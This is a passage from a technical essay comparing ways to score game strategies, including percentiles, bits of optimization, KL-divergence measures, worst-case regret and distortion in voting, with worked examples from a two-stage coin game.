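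Altair's own measure for change over time is *relative optimization*, the bits of the later state minus the bits of the earlier one. Going from D to B in the example gains 1.415 − 0.193 = 1.222 bits. The sum of these changes over a long play depends only on the first and last states, because the intermediate terms cancel, so it does not combine the results of the separate periods. For systems that tend to rise or fall anyway, he subtracts the average change across a range of starting conditions, so that a player gets no credit for a trend they did not cause.

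One defence of counting only the last state is that it contains everything that matters. If a player values having known or experienced something, their memory of it is part of their final mental state. This defence works if the ranking covers the player's mind as well as the outside world, but in most games it doesn't. A chess result, for example, doesn't record whether the loser enjoyed the middle game. *Order-theoretic optimization* observes that an ordering is enough to show whether a trajectory is rising, but that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires a probability measure or a utility function.

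The scorer can avoid combining periods by ranking complete plays, so that "A, A, E" has its own place in the order. But with five possible states in each of ten periods, there are nearly ten million complete plays to rank.

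## Scoring a strategy by its rank among alternative strategies

Outcome-rank scores can put Safe-B behind Risky-AC because they average ranks over the coin toss. A scorer who ranks whole strategies avoids this by averaging the utilities first. The scorer works out each strategy's expected utility, puts the strategies in order, and reports the share that do no better than the one under review. This share is the *strategy percentile*:

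percentile(s) = Σ μ(s') · Θ[EU(s) − EU(s')].

The sum runs over all alternatives s', including s itself. Each alternative has a weight μ(s'), and the weights add up to 1. Θ is 1 if the number in brackets is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so ties count in the strategy's favour. With equal weights on the six reduced strategies of the two-stage example, Safe-B scores 100 per cent, Risky-AC 83 per cent and Safe-D 17 per cent.

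The percentile has no units, and it stays the same if the scorer doubles every utility or adds 50 to each. But ordering the strategies still requires cardinal utilities. If B's utility falls from 90 to 60, Safe-B drops to 83 per cent and Risky-AC rises to 100. A scorer who knows only the ranking of outcomes can use stochastic dominance to bound each percentile. Safe-B dominates three strategies, so its percentile is at least 67, and Risky-AC dominates four, so its percentile is at least 83. Either could be as high as 100.

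### Ranking a move against its alternatives

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, use a percentile to judge the members of large systems of learning programs, such as the ones that route traffic through a communications network. They did not want to use raw utility, which changes when somebody rescales the utility function. Nor did they want to penalize a player for missing a result that the other players had made impossible. They therefore hold the other players' moves fixed:

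intelligence_i(x) = ∫ dμ(x'_i) Θ[U_i(x_i, x_−i) − U_i(x'_i, x_−i)].

Here x_i is player i's move, x_−i is the other players' moves, and x'_i ranges over the alternatives to x_i. Wolpert and Tumer call the result the player's *intelligence*, although it describes only how one move compares with others. If the weights cover every move that affects the player's utility, a best response scores 1, and all players score 1 exactly when they are at a Nash equilibrium.

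A "move" can also be a whole strategy, in which case the alternatives share the same past and differ only from a chosen moment onward. Risky-AC scores 83 per cent from the start of the game but 100 per cent from just after the first move, when only the four Risky strategies remain.

Any increasing transformation of U_i, such as cubing it, leaves the player's intelligence unchanged because the joint moves stay in the same order. Wolpert and Tumer note that intelligence, as a function of the player's own move, is also a utility function with the same ordering as the original. They report a proof that any way of standardizing utilities that has this property and certain other simple ones must have the same form as intelligence.

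Chance complicates matters. If the scorer treats the coin as another player whose move is fixed, the formula compares strategies after the toss:

| Strategy | Percentile after heads | Percentile after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-B | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Risky-AC | 100% | 83% | 92% |

Risky-AC is ahead again, for much the same reason as before. After heads, two of the six strategies reach A and so beat Safe-B, although only by 10. If the scorer instead gives equal weight to all sixteen full strategies, Safe-B and Risky-AC tie at 87.5 per cent. Wolpert and Tumer note that a player who chooses as well as possible on limited information will generally have an intelligence below 1 in the situation that actually arises. To put the best strategy first, the scorer has to average the utilities before ranking.

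### Mixed strategies

*A Predictive Theory of Games* (Wolpert, 2005) applies the idea to mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each option. The paper is about how an outside scientist should predict what players will do, and its main model uses cardinal utilities. Wolpert also suggests an alternative that needs only an ordering of mixed strategies. Under this alternative, a player is "just as smart" in two situations if the same fraction of other mixed strategies would have had a higher expected utility in each.

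A strategy's rank among mixtures may not be invariant, because an increasing transformation of the utilities of the individual options can change the order of the mixtures. Suppose a player can choose only Safe-B (90), Risky-AC (70), Safe-D (10) or a random mixture of them. We can draw the mixtures as a triangle with one pure strategy at each corner, and give equal weight to equal areas. The mixtures worth exactly 70 form a straight line from the Risky-AC corner to the point on the opposite side that mixes 75 per cent Safe-B with 25 per cent Safe-D. Mixtures worth less than 70 fill 75 per cent of the triangle, so Risky-AC's percentile is 75.

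If the 70 drops to 40 and the other two values stay the same, Risky-AC is still second of the three pure strategies, but its percentile among the mixtures falls to 37.5. In both cases the percentile equals the strategy's position in the range from worst to best, which is one minus its proportional regret. The rank among mixtures therefore depends on the sizes of the utility differences, unlike the rank among pure strategies. Wolpert allows for this by letting the player's mixed strategy change along with the utilities. His suggestion is therefore a condition on how a player adapts, and it doesn't imply that a fixed mixed strategy keeps its rank.

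### When a player's rank matches the group's

The same move can have different percentiles for the player's own utility and for a utility that the whole group shares. In the earlier example of two self-driving cars, both take the motorway and get 3 each. If one car switched to the coastal road, it would get 2, so staying has a percentile of 100 for that car's own utility. But switching would raise the total from 6 to 8, so staying has a percentile of 50 for the total.

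A system is *factored* if the two percentiles agree for every player and every combination of moves. Any change of move that raises a player's own utility then also raises the shared one, and the reverse. The simplest factored system gives every player the shared utility as their own. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, describe a more general kind, the *difference utility*:

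g_i(x) = G(x) − D(x_−i),

where G is the shared utility and D is any function that ignores player i's own move. Since D stays the same when player i changes moves, g_i and G always change by the same amount.

For the cars, let D be the total utility if the car that is choosing were not on the road. With the other car on the motorway, D is 6. Staying on the motorway is then worth 6 − 6 = 0 and switching is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the car switches. For the car still on the motorway, D is now 2. Staying is worth 8 − 2 = 6 and moving to the coastal road is worth 0 − 2 = −2, so it stays. The cars reach the best possible total, 8, by each following its own utility.

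If all players in a factored system have an intelligence of 1, no single player can raise the shared utility by changing moves. Two players might still raise it by changing moves together. For example, if everyone drives on the left, no driver can improve matters by switching alone, even if it would be slightly better for everyone to drive on the right.

A factored utility can also be hard to learn from. When hundreds of players share a utility, each player's effect on it is hard to detect among everyone else's. A difference utility can subtract much of this noise. Wolpert and colleagues tested both kinds on the problem of packing 20 items into as few bins as possible, with a learning program choosing the bin for each item. After 200 steps, programs given the shared utility used 7.8 bins on average, compared with 3.3 for those given a difference utility. Both systems were factored, so the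 gap reflects how easily the programs could learn.

A player would learn best from a utility that depends only on its own move, but *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a factored system generally cannot give every player such a utility. A high percentile for a player's own utility is therefore evidence of good learning, but it is evidence about the group only if the system is factored or close to it.

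### Bits for strategies

In a large game, most of the interesting strategies may have percentiles above 99.9. As with outcomes, a logarithm spreads them out:

bits(s) = −log₂ P(a randomly drawn strategy does at least as well as s).

*Measuring Optimization Power* briefly mentions scoring a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. This works if the scorer knows the plan's probable consequences or measures them repeatedly. Yudkowsky notes that this score requires a utility function, whereas his score for outcomes needs only a ranking.

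The chance of randomly drawing a strategy with at least b bits is at most 1 in 2ᵇ. By definition, at most 1 in 2ᵇ draws do at least as well as the worst strategy with at least b bits, and those draws include every other strategy with at least b bits.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, proposed a related measure that gives simple strategies more weight. Each strategy has a complexity C, which combines the length of a program that produces it with the memory it needs and the logarithm of its computing time. The weight is proportional to 2 to the power −C, so a program one bit longer gets half the weight. For a given utility function and given beliefs about the environment, her measure is essentially the number of bits above, with strategies drawn according to these weights. (Her full definition also covers players whose utility function is unknown.)

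Kosoy defines her measure using the simplest strategy that does at least as well as the one being scored. This is closely related to the probability of drawing a strategy that does at least as well, because the simplest such strategy has the largest weight. If its complexity is 30, for example, that probability cannot be much below 1 in 2³⁰. A player therefore gains nothing from a complicated strategy if a simple one would do equally well.

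### The choice of weights

A strategy's score in bits depends heavily on how the scorer weights the strategies. The table uses two weightings for the two-stage example. The first gives equal weight to each of the six reduced strategies. The second gives equal weight to each of the sixteen full strategies, so Safe-B and Safe-D each count four times and each Risky strategy counts twice.

| Strategy | Percentile, six strategies | Percentile, sixteen strategies | Bits, six strategies | Bits, sixteen strategies |
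|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-B | 100% | 100% | 2.58 | 2.00 |
| Risky-AC | 83% | 75% | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| Risky-AE | 67% | 63% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risky-CC | 50% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Risky-CE | 33% | 38% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Safe-D | 17% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Safe-B is one of six strategies in the first case, so it scores log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. In the second case its share is a quarter, so it scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The order of the strategies is the same in every column, and the weights can never reverse it, because a strategy with a higher expected utility matches or beats every strategy that a worse one matches or beats. This is an advantage over bits for outcomes, where changing the default distribution moved Safe-B from first place to third.

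Equal weights on the full strategies give the same probabilities as choosing at random at every decision point. They also make the score less sensitive to irrelevant choices. Suppose a player who gets B must then pick one of ten colours of wrapping paper, which makes no difference to the utility. Safe-B now accounts for ten of the fifteen reduced strategies, and its score on that list falls from 2.58 bits to 0.58. On the full list it stays at 2 bits, because a random player still reaches B a quarter of the time. But the full-list score still depends on how the rules divide up the choices. If a player who opens with Safe instead picks among D and ten colours of B in a single step, a random player reaches B much more often and Safe-B's score drops to 1.14 bits.

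A scorer can also restrict the weights to the alternatives that a player considers, or to small changes in the current strategy. Wolpert and Tumer describe both options. They call a state in which every player scores 1 an effective Nash equilibrium under the first restriction and a local Nash equilibrium under the second. A perfect score then shows only that no alternative in the restricted set does better. For example, suppose the alternatives to the version of Risky-AC with an unused instruction to choose D after Safe each differ from it in only one instruction. None does better, so its percentile is 100, even though its regret is 20.

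We can also compare a strategy with what competent players do. Yudkowsky observes that people do this when they judge how impressive a solution is. They give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would struggle to find them. If half of all experienced players use Safe-B, it scores 1 bit among them. This comparison suits a tournament, but a strategy's score will fall as the players improve, even if the strategy stays the same.

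Weighting by simplicity makes the biggest difference when a game repeats. Suppose a player uses Safe-B in ten games in a row. A player who chooses at random at every decision would match this with probability (1/4)¹⁰, which gives a score of 20 bits. But "always play Safe-B" is a single short rule, so its score under Kosoy's weights hardly grows with the number of games. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the machine had to search for good moves in every game.

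A strategy's simplicity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the complexity of every strategy by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters if the scores are in the thousands of bits. In the two-stage example, where the scores on both lists are below 3 bits, the choice of language could affect the score more than the choice of strategy does.

### Small gaps, large gaps and ties

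The percentile depends on how many strategies do better, but not on how much better they do. In the two-stage example, Risky-AC is at 83 per cent among the six strategies and has a regret of 20. If B were worth 70.01, Risky-AC's regret would be 0.01 and its percentile would still be 83. A player deciding whether to spend time looking for a better strategy would need to know which case applied.

Adding worse strategies to a game can give any strategy a high rank. If the game had another 94 strategies, all worth less than 10, Safe-D would move from the 17th percentile to the 95th, but its regret would still be 80.

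Ties can be even more misleading. Suppose a safe has 1,000 possible codes, and the one that opens it earns 100 while the others earn nothing. A wrong code earns the worst possible result, but its percentile is 99.9, because the percentile counts ties in the strategy's favour and only one code does better. Its score in bits is zero, because that score counts ties against the strategy and every code does at least as well. When there are many ties, it helps to report separately the shares of alternatives that do worse, equally well and better, which for a wrong code are 0, 99.9 and 0.1 per cent.

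Wolpert also proposes a measure of rationality that does respond to the size of the gaps. It compares a strategy with a hypothetical player who picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β · EU). This player chooses at random when β = 0 and picks the better options more often as β increases. The strategy's score is the β at which the player's average utility equals the strategy's own. Among the six strategies, Risky-AC scores about 0.033, which corresponds to a player who picks Safe-B about twice as often as Risky-AC. If B were worth 70.01, the score would be about 0.38. However, the score depends on the unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities halves it.

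### Estimating the rank of a very good strategy

In a game with too many strategies to list, a scorer can draw some at random and count how many do at least as well as the one being scored. This works for ordinary strategies, since 1,000 draws estimate the percentile of a strategy near the middle of the ranking with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Estimating the score by sampling alternative strategies fails for very good strategies. If only one strategy in a million does at least as well, the score is about 20 bits, but 10,000 draws have a 99 per cent chance of finding none. The scorer can then conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true share is below about 3 in 10,000, which means a score of at least 11.7 bits. Ruling out a share above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million draws without a success. Estimating the share itself with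 a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million draws. Each extra bit doubles the number of draws needed in both cases.

When the game involves chance, each draw may also require many plays. By the earlier calculation, estimating one strategy's expected utility to within 5 points on a scale of 100 can take 738 plays. Three million draws would then take over two billion plays, and estimation errors would still affect the score. If luck makes one mediocre strategy in a thousand look better than the strategy under review, the reported score will be about 10 bits instead of 20. Retesting the apparent winners on new plays removes most of these false successes.

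The scorer can sometimes evaluate an optimal strategy without sampling. Backward induction shows which options are best, and the chance of choosing all of them at random is the product of the chances of choosing each one. For Safe-B, this is ½ for opening with Safe times ½ for choosing B, or ¼, which gives the 2 bits in the table. This method doesn't work for a slightly suboptimal strategy, because many different combinations of mistakes can give the same expected utility.

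Sampling in stages can help score strategies that very few others match. The scorer draws 1,000 strategies, notes their median expected utility, and then draws the next 1,000 only from strategies above that median. Each stage halves the remaining share, so 20 stages reach about one in a million with 20,000 draws. It is hard to draw from the better strategies without searching through all the others. The usual method makes small random changes to good strategies it has found and keeps the results that stay above the current median. If some good strategies are very different from these, and everything in between is poor, the method can miss them and report too many bits.

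## Choosing between regret and rank scores

In the two-stage example, Safe-B ranks first by regret and third by bits of optimization, and it ties with Risky-AC on equally spaced rank points. A scorer can choose between such scores by deciding in advance what properties a score should have and checking which scores have them.

### Seven requirements

*Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) lists requirements of this kind for a measure that compares a strategy's outcomes with a default distribution and also takes account of utilities. The first six rows of the table are the paper's formal requirements. The last row is a fault that MacDermott and Oldenziel had found in an earlier proposal. They cover it with an informal requirement that a measure should be "interesting and not weird".

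| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Unchanged by rescaling | Double every utility. The score should stay the same. |
| Unchanged by shifting | Add 50 to every utility. The score should stay the same. |
| Continuous | Change a utility or a probability very slightly. The score should barely change. |
| Zero for no gain | Score a strategy with the same expected utility as the default. The result should be 0. |
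| Rising with expected utility | Compare two strategies. The one with the higher expected utility should score higher. |
| Averaging | Toss a fair coin to choose between two strategies. The score of this mixture should be the mean of their scores. |
| Unaffected by impossible outcomes | Add an outcome that neither the default nor the strategy can reach. The score should stay the same. |

The tests on the list are written for scores where higher is better, so it is easier to apply them to the *gain*, which is the strategy's expected utility minus the default's, than to regret. In the two-stage example, the default is random play, which has an expected utility of 47.5, so Safe-B gains 42.5 and Risky-AC gains 22.5. A strategy's gain and regret always add up to 42.5 in this game, so either can be calculated from the other. The gain passes every test except rescaling.

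Bits of optimization use only the order of the outcomes, so they pass both tests on the utility scale. They pass the averaging test but fail the next two tests in the two-stage example, where random play averages 0.95 bits instead of 0 and Risky-AC scores higher than Safe-B. They are also discontinuous. If B's utility rises gradually from 90 to 100, A's score stays at 3 bits until B's utility equals A's, then drops to 1.415 bits because B now counts as an outcome at least as good as A.

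The utility-weighted version of the measure, which uses shares of the default's expected utility in place of probabilities, fails the same three tests. MacDermott and Oldenziel give an example with outcomes worth 0, 4 and 8:

| | Worth 0 | Worth 4 | Worth 8 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 3 |
| Strategy | ⅜ | ½ | ⅛ | 3 |

The outcome worth 8 contributes 2 of the default's 3 units, so it scores log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits, and the other two outcomes score 0. The strategy therefore gets ⅛ · 0.585 = 0.07 bits even though it gains nothing. The score also fails the last test because it depends on the worst outcome.

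In 2012 Alex Altair suggested dividing expected utility's rate of growth by its current size, so that a constant score would mean exponential growth. The equivalent for a single strategy is the gain divided by the absolute value of the default's expected utility, which is 0.89 for Safe-B and 0.47 for Risky-AC. Adding 50 to every utility lowers Safe-B's score to 0.44, so the measure fails the shifting test. It is also undefined when the default's expected utility is zero.

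Another approach, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* credits to John Wentworth, translates utilities directly into bits. It gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, then uses a code that gives more likely outcomes shorter descriptions. A strategy with a higher expected utility then needs fewer bits on average to describe its outcome, and the saving equals the difference in expected utility. Safe-B saves 20 bits compared with Risky-AC, or 40 if we double the utilities, so these bits are just units of utility.

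### What the requirements leave

MacDermott and Oldenziel prove that a score meets all six formal requirements only if it has the form

score(s) = α · [EU(s) − EU₀],

where EU₀ is the default's expected utility and α is a positive number that may depend on the utility function and the default, but not on the strategy. The proof has four steps:

1. Let v(o) be the score for reaching outcome o with certainty. By the averaging requirement, a strategy's score is the average of v over its outcomes, Σ P_s(o) · v(o).
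2. Scores rise with expected utility, so averages of v must rank all lotteries as averages of U do. The uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then gives v = αU + β, with α > 0.
3. A strategy that gains nothing must score zero, so β = −α · EU₀. This gives the formula.
4. The remaining requirements restrict α. It must halve when all the utilities double, stay the same when they shift, and change smoothly with the utilities and the default.

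For the result to hold, the player must not be indifferent between all outcomes. If we shrink every utility towards zero, the score should stay the same under the rescaling requirement, but by continuity it should approach zero, the score for total indifference.

In any one game, the ratio between two strategies' scores is the same for all scores of this form. Safe-B scores 42.5/22.5 ≈ 1.9 times as much as Risky-AC whatever α is. This disappointed MacDermott and Oldenziel, who had hoped for a measure of optimization as fruitful as Claude Shannon's measure of information but found that their requirements led back to expected utility. They leave open whether some subtle choice of α might still be interesting. The result helps someone who only wants to score strategies, because anyone who accepts the six requirements can use ordinary gain or regret and only has to choose a unit.

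A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already proposed replacing bits with a score linear in utility, and suggested two possible units. One is the standard deviation of the default's utility, which is 38.0 for random play in the example. The other is the difference between the default's utility and the highest possible utility.

| Gain divided by | Safe-B | Risky-AC | When it goes wrong |
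|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the default (38.0) | 1.12 | 0.59 | The default always yields the same utility |
| Distance from the default to the best outcome (52.5) | 0.81 | 0.43 | The best outcome is out of reach |
| Distance from the default to the best strategy (42.5) | 1.00 | 0.53 | Nobody can find the best strategy |

Of the three, only the standard deviation passes the test of impossible outcomes without knowing which strategies are available. If the rules included a jackpot worth 1,000 that no strategy could win, Safe-B's score in the second row would fall to 0.04. Dividing regret by the gap between the optimum and random play is one way to normalize it, and the last row is one minus the result.

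### Difficulty and desirability

One commenter on *Optimisation Measures* rejected two of the requirements, that the score be zero when there is no gain and that it rise with expected utility. Suppose somebody who wants to maximize income can either take a menial job or successfully rob a person at gunpoint. Under these requirements, the job must score higher if it pays more, even though the robbery is much harder to pull off. The commenter wondered whether optimization should be about how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is.

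The authors replied that this view is reasonable, but that we may want to give credit only for *useful* optimization. A robber who neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it has done something difficult for little benefit. They added that if we dropped the two requirements, we would need a different account of what the measure is meant to capture.

The choice depends on the score's purpose. Someone worried about what a robber might do next would care about how difficult the outcome was to achieve, since difficulty indicates skills that could serve other goals. A score for how close a strategy comes to maximizing utility must instead depend on how desirable the outcome is, and the robber's skill needs a separate measure. Bits of optimization don't measure that skill either, as the earlier example of the two equally easy buttons showed.

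### The smallest change that does as well

MacDermott and Oldenziel also present a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, which drops the averaging requirement. It measures how far a probability distribution is from the default, and scores a strategy by the smallest departure that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. Any further departure the strategy causes does not raise its score.

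The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(o) · log₂[p(o)/q(o)],

which is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. MacDermott and Oldenziel put the default P₀ first:

score(s) = min D(P₀ ‖ p′), over all distributions p′ with an expected utility of at least EU(s).

For Safe-B, the nearest distribution worth 90 gives A a probability of 65 per cent, B 25, C 5, D 3 and E 2, and diverges from random play by 1.39 bits. A strategy worth less than the default gets a negative score, whose size is the smallest divergence between the strategy's own outcomes and any distribution at least as good as the default.

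| Strategy | Expected utility | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-B | 90 | 1.39 |
| Risky-AC | 70 | 0.27 |
| Risky-AE | 50 | 0.003 |
| Risky-CC | 40 | −0.19 |
| Risky-CE | 20 | −0.56 |
| Safe-D | 10 | −0.78 |

This is the order by expected utility, which ordinary bits did not give. The drawback is that a scorer cannot calculate a strategy's score by averaging the scores of individual plays. For example, if a player tosses a fair coin to choose between Safe-B and Risky-AE, the mixture is worth 70 and so scores 0.27, the same as Risky-AC, whereas the mean of the two strategies' scores is 0.70.

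MacDermott and Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance are possible, and putting the new distribution first, D(p′ ‖ P₀), has some advantages. The scores for strategies better than the default are then 1.05 bits for Safe-B and 0.26 for Risky-AC, which keeps them in the same order as before. But a strategy that reached A for certain would score 3 bits, the usual figure for A, instead of infinity. We can also measure how much of a strategy's divergence was unnecessary. Safe-B's actual outcomes diverge from random play by 2 bits, of which 1.05 were necessary, and Risky-AC's diverge by 1.5 bits, of which only 0.26 were necessary. With the default first, both divergences are infinite, because each strategy rules out outcomes that random play sometimes reaches.

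The reversed version also has a simple interpretation over repeated games. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that n rounds of random play average at least 90 is at most 2 to the power −1.05n, or about 1 in 1,500 for ten rounds. For an average of at least 70 over ten rounds, the limit is about 1 in 6.

The published formula can misrank strategies that do worse than the default. MacDermott and Oldenziel state that the score always rises with expected utility, but the negative part depends on the whole distribution of the strategy's outcomes, and a widely spread distribution can need less correction than a concentrated one. Suppose a player opens with Risky, then after heads takes A 60 per cent of the time and C otherwise, and after tails takes E. This strategy is worth 38, less than the 40 for Risky-CC, but it scores −0.03, while Risky-CC scores −0.19. A footnote to the post describes an alternative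 for deliberate harm, which uses the smallest departure from the default that does at least as badly as the strategy being scored. This version depends only on expected utility and ranks the two strategies correctly, giving −0.05 for the mixed strategy and −0.03 for Risky-CC. It is the better choice for losses if a scorer wants a single scale.

### Worst-case regret from a ranking

All these scores need cardinal utilities. A scorer who has only the ranking from A to E can't compute regret, but can work out how large it might be. If A is worth 1 and E is worth 0, the utilities of B, C and D can be any numbers b, c and d with 1 ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d ≥ 0. Stochastic dominance has already ruled out every strategy except Safe-B, worth b, and Risky-AC, worth (1 + c)/2.

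Each strategy can have a regret of up to 0.5, half the distance from the worst outcome to the best. If B is worth hardly more than E, the player should have gone for A by choosing Risky-AC. In the extreme case where b = c = d = 0, Safe-B is worth 0 and Risky-AC is worth 0.5. Risky-AC is the mistake if B is almost as good as A and C is nearly worthless. When b = 1 and c = 0, it is worth 0.5 and Safe-B is worth 1.

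A player who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two strategies loses half as much in either case, so the mixture's worst-case regret is 0.25. No other strategy has a lower worst-case regret without more information. In the original game, with b = 0.9 and c = 0.4, the mixture has a regret of 0.1 compared with zero for Safe-B, because the mixture also protects against utilities that turned out not to apply.

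To find the worst-case regret, the scorer only needs to check four *step functions*, each of which assigns 1 to every outcome down to some level and 0 to everything below it. Any utilities that respect the ranking are a weighted average of these functions. In the original game, the weights are the drops in utility between adjacent outcomes: 0.1 from A to B, 0.5 from B to C, 0.3 from C to D and 0.1 from D to E. The regret under an average of utility functions is never more than the average of the regrets under each, so one of the step functions always gives the highest regret.

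If utility is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some level, a strategy's expected utility is its probability of reaching that level or better. The test for stochastic dominance uses these same probabilities, so its table also gives worst-case regret. At each level, the strategy's regret is the highest probability in the column minus its own, and the worst-case regret is the largest of these differences.

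| Strategy | A | B or better | C or better | D or better | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Risky-AC | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Even mixture of the two | ¼ | ¾ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Risky-AE | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0.5 |
| Risky-CC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky-CE | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Safe-D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Risky-AE ties with Risky-AC on worst-case regret, even though Risky-AC dominates Risky-AE, because worst-case regret depends only on the largest gap. The scorer should therefore check for dominance first.

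The answer also depends on how the scorer fixes the scale. Suppose the five utilities must be non-negative and add up to 1, as is common in research on voting. Safe-B's worst-case regret is still 0.5, but Risky-AC's falls to 0.25, because if B is as good as A, they must share the total and each is worth at most 0.5. Risky-AC now looks like the safer choice, although the scorer has learned nothing new about the player. The scale from worst to best outcome is easier to justify for a single player, because adding another outcome in the middle doesn't change what B can be worth.

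### Narrowing the range of utilities

The same method works when the scorer knows more than the ranking. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to games in which the player earns rewards move by move and nobody has specified the rewards exactly. Let 𝒰 be the set of reward functions that fit what is known. They define

maximum regret of s = max over U in 𝒰 of [best expected utility under U − EU_U(s)],

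and choose the strategy with the smallest maximum regret. If that figure is δ, no other strategy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whatever the true rewards are.

An older alternative is to choose the strategy with the highest guaranteed utility. If we know only the ranking in the coin game, Safe-B guarantees 0 and Risky-AC guarantees 0.5, so this rule picks Risky-AC with no hedging. It penalizes Safe-B heavily for the case in which B is worthless, but does not account for how much Risky-AC would lose if B were excellent. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it counts a low result against a strategy only if another strategy would have done better under the same rewards.

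When the maximum regret is too high, the scorer can ask the player for more information. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", which a scorer can rephrase as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. They tested ways of choosing the questions on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. The best method asked about rewards that mattered for the current strategy or its strongest alternative. It found a provably optimal strategy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50.

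Another method always asked about the reward with the widest range of possible values. It cut the total width of the ranges to 16 per cent of the original, compared with 68 per cent for the best method, but its regret fell more slowly. In a larger test, on allocating computing resources between two servers, the best method reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the 900 rewards. Most of the utility function can therefore remain unknown without affecting the choice of strategy.

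In the two-stage example, a single question is enough to identify the best strategy. If the player prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C, Safe-B is best. Otherwise, Risky-AC is best. Regan and Boutilier warn that comparing whole strategies directly is mentally demanding, as it would be in a game where each strategy had dozens of possible outcomes.

Assumptions about the shape of the utility function can also lower the worst-case regret. Safe-B's regret is half the difference between the step from A to B and the step from B to C, if the first step is larger. If the scorer can assume that no single step covers more than half the range, the worst-case regret of both strategies drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and that of the even mixture drops to 0.125.

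### Distortion in voting

Elections pose a very similar problem. The coin gives two equally likely situations, and a scorer who knows only how outcomes rank in each must judge which strategy has the highest average utility. In an election, each voter corresponds to a side of the coin. The voting rule receives only the voters' rankings but should choose the candidate with the highest total utility. The main difference is that each voter has their own utility function.

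*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced a measure of how much total utility can be lost when votes contain only rankings. The intended voters were software agents that assign exact utilities to candidates but have to vote by ranking them. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the highest possible total utility divided by the total utility of the rule's winner, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings.

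*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Half the voters prefer candidate a to candidate b, and half prefer b to a. The rankings give no reason to choose either, so a may win. But a's supporters may barely care, valuing each candidate at about ½, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. With n voters, a's total value is then about n/4 and b's is about 3n/4, a distortion of about 3.

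Analyses usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Under this assumption, electing the candidate with the most first-place votes gives a distortion of at most 1 + m(m − 1) for m candidates, or 91 for ten candidates. No deterministic rule can do better than order m². Randomness can reduce the distortion, just as the even mixture halved the worst-case regret in the coin game. The best rules that choose the winner by a weighted lottery have a distortion of order √m.

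*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) shows that step functions are the worst case in elections too. For any set of rankings, distortion is highest when each voter values their top few candidates equally and the rest at zero. Ebadian and colleagues use this result to find the lottery with the lowest distortion for a particular election by solving a fairly small linear program. They also compute the exact distortion of several rules for up to five candidates. The exact figures are much lower than the general formulas imply and can change which rule looks best, so a scorer with few alternatives should calculate the worst case directly.

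Assuming that voters and candidates are points in a space, and that each voter's cost is their distance to the winner, can reduce the loss far more. Under this assumption, the best rule without randomness has a distortion of 3, however many candidates there are. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) report in *Distortion in Online Voting* that the best distortion a randomized rule can guarantee is between 2.1126 and 2.1372.

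Ghasemi and colleagues study elections in which candidates appear one at a time. After each arrival, a committee either keeps its current choice or switches to the newcomer, and it can never return to anyone it has rejected. This resembles the secretary problem, except that the committee may choose a candidate and later switch to another. With costs based on distance, the lowest distortion that any deterministic rule can guarantee rises from 3 to at least √13 ≈ 3.6. With utilities that add up to 1, the effect is much larger. For 64 voters and ten candidates, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 423, compared with the 91 that is achievable when all candidates are present from the start. Knowing only rankings therefore does more harm when decisions are sequential and irreversible.

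Like any ratio of utilities, distortion depends on the zero point. It can also be very large when little is at stake. Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, therefore also measure the difference in utility, as worst-case regret per voter. In the example with two candidates, b's total exceeds a's by n/2, so the regret is 0.5 per voter. They prove that 0.5 is the lowest regret any rule can guarantee if it elects a single winner without randomness, and that no lottery can guarantee less than 0.25.

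Caragiannis and colleagues used real and simulated votes to compare a rule that minimizes worst-case regret with one that minimizes worst-case distortion. The regret rule did better on average, even when they judged both rules by distortion. Kahng and Kehne (2022), in *Worst-Case Voting When the Stakes Are High*, also argue for using differences rather than ratios when one alternative may be much better for everyone than the rest. Both results support scoring strategies by regret rather than distortion.

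### Which score to use

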